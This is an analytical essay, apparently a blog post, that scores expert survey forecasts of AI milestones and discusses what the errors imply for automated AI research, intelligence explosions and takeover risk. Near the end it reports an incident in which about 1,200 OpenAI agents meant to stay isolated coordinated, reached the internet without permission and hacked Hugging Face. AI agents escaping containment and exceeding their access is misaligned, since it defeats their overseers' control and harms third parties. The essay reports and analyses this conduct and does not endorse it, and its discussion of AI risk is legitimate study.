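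In the fixed-probabilities group, the median forecasts for this task were a 10% chance within 10 years, 50% within 50 years and 90% within 90 years. The match may be a coincidence, but it suggests that respondents were guessing roughly, and perhaps that a few misread the question. Misreading can't explain the whole error, because the fixed-years group gave only a 40% chance that machines would do the task within 50 years.

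The panel put the 2023 task about famous unsolved problems 27 years away. In the full wording, which Grace and colleagues give in an appendix, the machine receives a list of such problems and has to solve one "without more input from humans". Read literally, that rules out even a hint about which method to try.

The Navier–Stokes solution may not meet this condition. According to Live Science, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with a colleague at Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, the agents found the proof but people supplied an important idea, and AI would have to solve a different problem to reach the milestone. Even if an undisputed solution took until 2030, the 2023 forecast would still be about 20 years too late.

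The 2022 panel did much better than the 2016 panel on both of the original mathematics tasks, but the 2016 panel was much closer on question answering. Alexander gives the 2022 medians as 2027 for the Putnam, about one and a half years too late, and 2037 for theorems, about eleven years too late.

Mathematics suits machines partly because a computer can check the answers. For one Putnam problem, AxiomProver produced 8 million tokens in 165 minutes and ended with a proof of 1,333 lines. A person would find a proof that long tedious to check, but Lean can check it and accepts it only if every step is valid. A system can therefore try huge numbers of ideas and discard those that fail. A computer has no comparable way to check whether a bank's customer is annoyed or a novel is good. The 2016 respondents may have thought about how hard mathematics is for people, and given less weight to how easily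 a machine could check its answers.

### Running, laundry and video games

Levermore scored the forecasts in 2023 and found that games and robotics had progressed more slowly than the panel expected. Machines have since achieved one of the robotics tasks almost exactly when the panel predicted.

| Task | 2016 median for an even chance | 2016 chance by mid-2026 | 2022 median | Outcome | Error in 2016 |
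|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beat the fastest runners over 5 km of city streets | 2026 | 30% | 2032 | April 2026 | 0.2 years late |
| Assemble any LEGO set | 2026 | 57.5% | 2027 | not done by June 2023 | unknown |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | around the start of 2022 | 55% | 2027 | not done by June 2023 | at least 1.5 years early |
| Beat the best StarCraft 2 players from video of the screen | 2021 | 70% | 2025 | not done by June 2023 | at least 2 years early |
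| Beat the best Angry Birds players on new levels | 2020 | 90% | 2024 | not done by June 2023 | at least 3 years early |

On 19 April 2026 a two-legged robot built by the phone maker Honor won a half-marathon for robots on the outskirts of Beijing in 50 minutes 26 seconds, compared with about 57 minutes for the human world record (Fortune, 2026). At the robot's average pace, 5 km takes just under 12 minutes. Sun, Tao and colleagues (2026) reported in *Can humanoid robots move beyond the games?* that in August another Honor robot ran 1,500 metres in 2 minutes 30 seconds, almost a minute faster than the human record. Robots have therefore beaten the best human times at distances both shorter and longer than 5 km.

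Neither race was a 5 km race against the fastest human runners, but the margins make that a technicality. Some robots in the half-marathon ran autonomously and people controlled others, according to CBS News (2026). The winner navigated by itself, though Jones (2026), in *Robot runners beat humans in Beijing half-marathon*, mentions a remote-controlled robot in the race. The survey required only "a bipedal robot body", so a remote-controlled winner might have counted too.

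In 2025, the forecast would have looked hopeless, and the 2022 panel's date of 2032 would have seemed much more sensible than 2026. Only six teams finished the first such race that year, and all of them took more than two and a half hours, according to China Today's *Showcasing Chinese technological speed* (2026). Most of the robots could hardly move without an operator.

This rapid progress is a reason for caution about the other four tasks in the table, because Levermore and Alexander both judged them unmet in 2023, more than three years ago. The 2016 forecasts for laundry, StarCraft and Angry Birds were certainly too early, but it is unclear by how much. The LEGO task was not forecast to be met until 2026.

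The lack of a demonstration is also weaker evidence of infeasibility for the two games than for laundry. A machine that folds clothes as fast as a shop employee would be worth a lot of money, so a company that had one would probably show it. A machine that beats people at Angry Birds would earn little. One of the best-funded labs could perhaps build one within a year if it wanted to. AI Impacts told respondents to ignore whether a lab would choose to do a task, so this one might count as feasible even though no machine has done it.

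The ten-year score depends heavily on these verdicts. If none of the four tasks was feasible by mid-2026, the fixed-probabilities group scores 0.67 on them and the fixed-years group 0.48. If all four were feasible, the scores are 0.07 and 0.12. The fixed-probabilities group gave higher probabilities to nearly everything, which is why it did better on the language tasks and could have done much worse on these four.

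The probabilities for all 32 tasks add up to the number each group expected machines to do by mid-2026, which was about 13 for the fixed-years group and about 18 for the fixed-probabilities group. Alexander counted 11 as done by June 2023, including transcription. Translation, the 5 km race and the Putnam, on a lenient reading, bring the count to 14. The true number is probably higher, because most of the verdicts on the other tasks also date from 2023. The fixed-years group was too pessimistic about language but may have been close on the total.

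Neither group correctly predicted the order in which AI would achieve the tasks. The panel expected Angry Birds to be among the first and the two mathematical tasks to be the last. AI has now solved a Millennium Prize problem, but no one has yet shown it beating the best Angry Birds players.

### Why five language successes are not five tests

Brier scoring counts each task as a separate test, but the five language tasks that machines have done were close to a single test, because the same kind of language model made all five possible. If such models had not arrived until 2030, machines would probably have missed all five.

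The fixed-years group's answers show how much this matters. If the five tasks were independent, the chance of machines doing all of them within ten years would be the product of the separate chances:

0.50 × 0.50 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.25 = 0.0125

An outcome with a one-in-80 chance would be strong evidence that the group was too pessimistic. But if the tasks depend entirely on one invention, machines will do all five whenever they do the least likely one, so the chance is 25%, which is unremarkable. For the fixed-probabilities group, the corresponding chances are about 10% and 50%.

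The truth lies between these extremes. WebGPT could explain things well while it still did badly on trivia, so success at one task didn't guarantee success at the others. A standard formula gives the number of independent tests that n related ones are worth, if every pair has the same correlation ρ:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Five tasks with a correlation of 0.5 provide as much evidence as 1.7 independent tests, and with a correlation of 0.8 they provide as much as 1.2. Nobody can measure the correlation from a single history, but any plausible value leaves the equivalent of far fewer than five independent tests. Choosing these tasks because machines had done them weakens the evidence further.

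Random assignment of the questions meant that mostly different people forecast the essay and translation milestones, so their individual mistakes should partly cancel out. This doesn't solve the problem, because both outcomes depended on the same technology.

Tasks outside language add more independent evidence, but less than one might expect from the number of tasks. The agents that solve mathematical problems came partly from the same advances in language models, so the errors on mathematics and on essays share a cause. The running robot depended much more on motors, balance and control, so the 5 km race is one of the more independent tests in the survey. The two framings also produced different forecasts for the race, with a 50% chance in one and 30% in the other.

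The 2022 panel's forecasts for the five language tasks were between two and ten years too late. These errors came largely from a single mistake, the panel's failure to see how close general-purpose language models were to doing all five tasks.

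## What the errors say about forecasts of takeoff

In the same surveys, researchers also forecast takeoff. Commentators have drawn four lessons for those forecasts from the panels' record on essays, translation and mathematics. Some conclude that AI will take over AI research sooner than researchers expect. Others conclude that the errors don't justify correcting the takeoff forecasts, that an error about a date has no bearing on speed, or that milestones are a poor guide to takeoff.

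### Forecasts of what follows HLMI

In 2016 AI Impacts asked respondents to assume that HLMI would exist at some point, and to estimate how likely machine intelligence was to speed up global technological progress dramatically, for example tenfold. The median estimates were 20% within two years of HLMI and 80% within thirty. The median estimates that there would be machines vastly better than people at every profession were 10% within two years and 50% within thirty.

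The median respondent also gave the argument for an intelligence explosion about an even chance of being broadly correct. Grace and colleagues got the same medians in 2022 and 2023, except that the thirty-year figure for vastly better machines rose to 60%. They conclude that the median respondent did not expect an intelligence explosion but took the possibility seriously.

These answers are only loosely consistent. A straight line from 20% at two years to 80% at thirty gives about 26% at five years, the period in the explosion argument, which is well below even odds. A respondent could still give these answers without strict contradiction, by accepting that a feedback loop might have this effect but not expecting it to.

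### When machines could do AI research

An intelligence explosion requires machines that can do AI research, so the forecast for when they will be able to do that job matters more than most. In 2016, respondents who were asked when machines would have an even chance of doing it gave a median of 50 years, or 2066. Those who were asked how likely it was within a given number of years gave medians of 0% for ten years, 1% for twenty and 10% for fifty.

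The median forecast for HLMI under the fixed-probabilities framing was 40 years. Since HLMI covers every task, the panel in effect expected machines to do every task a decade before they could do this one job. Different respondents answered the two questions, so no individual had to reconcile the contradictory forecasts.

The gap between HLMI and FAOL is a larger version of the same problem. These are the aggregate forecasts:

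| Event | 2016 panel | 2022 panel | 2023 panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of HLMI | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| 10% chance of FAOL | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| 50% chance of HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| 50% chance of FAOL | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |
| Years between the 50% dates | 77 | 104 | 69 |

Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap, but they point to two differences in the questions. Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. And before the FAOL question, respondents had to estimate when truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers could be automated, then name an occupation likely to be among the last that machines could take over. Thinking of a very hard case first may have led them to give later dates. In 2023 the largest group of answers, 91 in all, was computer and mathematical work, which is close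 to what the respondents do themselves.

A third method supports the earlier dates. Respondents estimated how far their own research area had come towards human-level performance since they entered it. Extending that progress at a constant rate gives a median wait of 19 years from 2023, compared with 24 years for HLMI and 93 for FAOL. Most respondents thought progress in their area had sped up during their careers, so 19 years may be too long. But human-level performance in one area is a much less demanding standard than HLMI.

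After ChatGPT's release, AI researchers shortened their forecasts for automating their own job more than their forecasts for HLMI. Between 2022 and 2023, the average expected wait in the fixed-probabilities group fell by about 22 years for machines that can do AI researchers' work and by about 12 years for HLMI. The 2023 panel still expected HLMI first.

### From mathematics to AI research

If researchers' forecasts about language were years too late, their forecasts about the automation of their own work may be too late as well. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel reached a similar conclusion from AI's progress in mathematics. Earlier in 2026, he would have put superintelligence most of a decade away, but in November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he predicted that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every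 field by 2030.

Patel's argument depends on how easily a machine can check its own work. In 2024 AI models could barely solve high-school competition problems, and two years later they solved a Millennium Prize problem. They still show little ability to invent new fields or come up with deep questions. That is a serious limitation in mathematics, where new concepts matter more than long lists of proofs. Patel thinks it matters much less in AI research, because a lab mainly wants to know whether a change makes training cheaper or a model better, and it can test that with an experiment.

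One objection to recursive self-improvement is that choosing what to measure is most of the work, since a system can score well on a bad measure without becoming more capable. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) replies that some measures are hard to cheat, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen, or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. Patel adds that improvements on one measure often carry over to others. Researchers designed the transformer for translation, but it also turned out to be good at predicting text in general and at generating images.

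The main direct evidence that AI is speeding up AI research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the results. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when other labs' models are included. Outsiders can't fully check the work, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

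In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) cite Anthropic's own figures, which show that the share of research and development work AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Extending recent trends, they tentatively estimate that AI will be able to complete months-long AI research projects by mid-2028.

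The best reply is that AI research may contain tasks that resemble phone banking more than mathematics. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Fifteen distinguished carrying out research from having good ideas, and they often expected the ideas to be harder for machines. Two thought the real difficulty was telling good ideas from bad ones. One PhD student argued that even experts struggle to recognise the rare important idea, and that models tend to learn what is typical in their data instead of what is exceptional.

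Events since then have weakened this reply but not refuted it. Chan and colleagues cite work in which AI was sometimes better than human experts at predicting which research ideas would succeed. They also report that GPT-6 failed some of OpenAI's debugging tasks, which experienced researchers could complete in hours or days.

In 2016, the panel's median forecast for automating the work of AI researchers was 2066. That now looks far too late, but the panel's errors on language are weak evidence of that. In the 2019 survey, researchers' dates for narrow milestones were not significantly correlated with their dates for HLMI. Evidence from inside AI labs is much more direct. If machines can do the whole job by 2030, the median forecast will have been 36 years too late, an error about as large as the panel's on mathematics.

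### Rescaling the date for HLMI

Anyone who still wants to use the language record to correct the HLMI date has to decide how large the language error was. For example, if ChatGPT met the school essay milestone when OpenAI released it, the wait was about 6.5 years from the 2016 survey. Dividing 6.5 by the number of years the panel had forecast gives a ratio, and multiplying the panel's 45-year wait for HLMI by that ratio gives a corrected forecast. The table shows the results for HLMI, and for the 122-year wait for FAOL, under each reading of the essay forecast.

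| Reading of the essay forecast | Forecast wait | Ratio | Corrected HLMI date | Corrected FAOL date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-probabilities median | 7 years | 0.93 | 2058 | 2129 |
| Aggregate | about 10 years | 0.65 | 2045 | 2095 |
| Fixed-years median | 20 years | 0.33 | 2031 | 2056 |

The corrected HLMI date varies by 27 years depending on which reading of a single forecast the calculation starts from. A reader could therefore pick the row that fits what they already expect, the last if they expect HLMI soon and the first if they don't, and still accurately say they had corrected for the experts' record.

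Using the same framing for the essay and HLMI doesn't solve this. The fixed-probabilities group expected HLMI in 40 years, and multiplying by its ratio of 0.93 gives 37 years, or 2053. The fixed-years group gave a 30% chance within 40 years, so its 50% point was later than that, and multiplying by its ratio of 0.33 gives a corrected date after 2029.

The choice of milestone matters even more. Phone banking was forecast to take six years but was still unresolved more than nine years after the survey. Scaling the HLMI forecast by that error would delay it to 2087 or later, while using the Putnam mathematics contest gives 2028. The task of proving publishable theorems, if judged leniently, gives late 2025, which has already passed without HLMI.

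The calculation also assumes that errors grow in proportion to the length of the forecast. If the panel's forecasts are instead too late by a fixed number of years, correcting for the 13.5-year error in the longest reading of the essay forecast moves the HLMI forecast only to 2047. A handful of milestones is too few to tell which assumption is better.

### Errors in both directions

In 2023, when the 2016 panel's errors looked evenly balanced, Alexander argued against correcting expert forecasts in either direction. People who expect AI soon tend to think experts are too conservative, and people who expect it late tend to think experts fall for hype. Forecasters already try to allow for both biases, so a critic who adjusts their dates replaces hundreds of considered guesses with one hasty one. Alexander concluded that AI able to do anything people can do would probably arrive between 2033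 and 2063.

Interviews from 2025 support the point that each side sees bias only in the other. Field and colleagues found that researchers at leading AI companies mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research, while academics were more likely to see major obstacles. A researcher who had left one of the companies said that people inside had watched sceptics' arguments fail year after year. Sceptics replied that companies that depend on investors have a reason to exaggerate. Academics also described a culture in which talking about an intelligence explosion could make someone look like a crank.

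Later results still show errors in both directions. Robots could run about when researchers expected, machines were slower than expected to fold laundry, and AI solved hard mathematics decades earlier than expected. The errors differ greatly in size, partly because of when they are measured. Ten years after a survey, a forecast can have proved at most ten years too early, but a forecast of 2066 for a milestone already reached can be forty years too late.

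The long-range forecasts are nevertheless evidence against Alexander's position. Only four of the 32 tasks had median forecasts of twenty years or more in 2016: the two mathematical tasks, writing a bestseller and translating a newly discovered language. Judged leniently, AI has done both mathematical tasks, which the panel gave no more than about a 10% chance of happening within ten years. The HLMI forecast was also long-range, so these two errors may be more relevant to it than the errors on laundry or factoid questions. But both errors are in mathematics, so they amount to little more than one surprise, and mathematics suits machines unusually well.

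The claim that experts have already allowed for their biases is also less plausible for the ESPAI. In 2023 only 7.6% of respondents told Grace and colleagues that they had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI would arrive. The claim is more plausible for people who forecast regularly, such as the experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly panel. It therefore seems reasonable to shift the ESPAI's long-range forecasts modestly earlier, though the record is too limited to say by how many years.

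### Dates and speeds

A panel that is wrong about when HLMI will arrive can still be right about what will happen next. AI Impacts separated the two questions by telling respondents to assume that HLMI already existed when estimating the speed-up. The two forecasts also didn't move together between the 2016 and 2023 surveys. The aggregate date for HLMI moved 14 years earlier, while the median chances of a tenfold speed-up stayed at 20% and 80%.

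The 2023 panel gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2047. If the 20% chance of a tenfold speed-up within two years applies no matter when HLMI arrives, the chance of HLMI by 2047 followed by such a speed-up is 0.5 × 0.2, or 10%. If someone raised the chance of HLMI by 2047 to 80% because of the language record, the combined chance would rise to 16%. The 20% would stay the same, and raising it would take a separate argument about how AI research works.

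Chan and colleagues review the evidence for such an argument. They focus on software improvements, because labs can use those at once, while better chips take years to design and manufacture. Each improvement acts like an addition to the research workforce, but also makes the next one harder to find. They measure the balance between these two effects with a number r, the returns to research effort. Once AI does all the research, progress speeds up if r is above 1, continues at the same rate if r equals 1, and slows down if r is below 1.

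Ho and Whitfill estimate r at between 1.2 and 1.9, based on past progress in three areas of AI research. Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed in this range and nothing else slowed progress, AI would be advancing at ten times today's pace within about a year and a half.

Small differences in r have large effects. In a simple model, each doubling of total research effort doubles software efficiency r times, and the AI workforce grows in proportion to efficiency. Once efficiency has grown by a factor S, the pace of progress has changed by this factor:

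S^((r − 1) / r)

For a tenfold pace, S, the software's efficiency relative to the start, has to reach 10^(r / (r − 1)). That is about 130 if r is 1.9. If r is 1.2, it is a million, and r would have to stay above 1 throughout that improvement.

Other limits could stop the process. Training a leading model can take three months or more. Experiments require computing power, and the limited data available suggest that software alone could not produce an explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest models. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear whether experiments have to grow this way.

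Researchers who have followed the same recent progress still disagree about these limits. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind gave a 10–20% chance that software improvements alone would produce an explosion within three years, while Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project put it above 50%. Erdil thought the evidence was too weak to show that the feedback would continue through many tenfold improvements. Kokotajlo gave slightly better than even odds that AI research would be fully automated in 2027, and thought a large acceleration would probably follow. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040.

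The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano is closer to Kokotajlo. If nobody slows AI development, he sees a one-in-three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year, according to Patel's summary, quoted in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

None of these three positions depends on whether researchers correctly dated the school essay. But the date of HLMI and the pace of progress are less separate than the survey questions suggest. AI could speed up AI research long before it can do every human job. As Patel points out, GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem but can't work as a video editor. An explosion could therefore start before HLMI and cause its arrival. In that case, a panel that expected AI to be able to do research later than it actually could would be wrong about both the date of HLMI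 and the pace of progress leading up to it. A question that asks only about progress after HLMI would also miss much of the acceleration.

The speed-up described in the survey also covers all technology, which may be slower to accelerate than AI. Chan and colleagues note that even superhuman AI might not accelerate technology much if physical experiments, supply chains and regulation still take time. AI progress could therefore become ten times faster without the outcome that respondents gave a 20% chance.

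### Milestones as warning signs

Language models learned to write essays, answer questions and translate without setting off an intelligence explosion. Some people therefore distrust milestones as warnings. One researcher at a leading AI company told Field and colleagues that reaching a threshold such as automated AI research might turn out to be "not that big of a deal". Another interviewee, who studies forecasting, said that the more concrete a threshold is, the less it has to do with the explosion people fear.

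The 2016 panel expected machines to write school essays in 2023 and to replace AI researchers in 2066, so it did not expect the second to follow soon after the first. People who believe in an intelligence explosion and people who doubt it could both have predicted that machines would write essays without one occurring, so the lack of an explosion in 2023 is hardly evidence for either side.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson gives the best reply in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026). He recalls that twenty years ago, many people dismissed the idea of a sudden AI takeover because they expected clear warning signs first. AI agents would break out of containment and hack websites together, and AI would solve major mathematical problems, perhaps even the Millennium Prize problems. Even sceptical colleagues would have agreed that this would be the time to panic. Both signs have now appeared.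 Chan and colleagues describe an incident in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation coordinated with one another, got onto the internet without permission and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Aaronson objects to people who promise to reconsider at the next milestone, then choose a new one when AI reaches it.

This is a fair criticism of people who made such promises. It doesn't show that every milestone they chose was a good predictor, since ignoring a warning sign they chose is inconsistent even if the sign was a poor one. A better sign would be part of the feedback loop, such as writing computer code, which helps improve the next model in a way that writing a school essay does not.

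The people Field and colleagues interviewed in 2025 mostly suggested signs of this kind when asked what would change their minds. Eight mentioned coding ability, five demonstrations such as success in mathematics contests or the discovery of new algorithms, and three a large boost to researchers' productivity, which one put at tenfold. AI has since passed many of the coding and mathematics tests. Chan and colleagues report that AI wrote more than 80% of approved code at Anthropic by May 2026, up from a few percent at the start of 2025.

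The productivity test is the closest to an explosion, and AI has not clearly passed it. METR's central estimate is a doubling of one company's pace on well-defined tasks, far short of tenfold. Chan and colleagues judge that the gains are not yet large enough to trigger an explosion, but that newer systems are probably approaching that level. Lorica reports that the METR team found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says the assessment persuaded many people to expect self-improving AI sooner.
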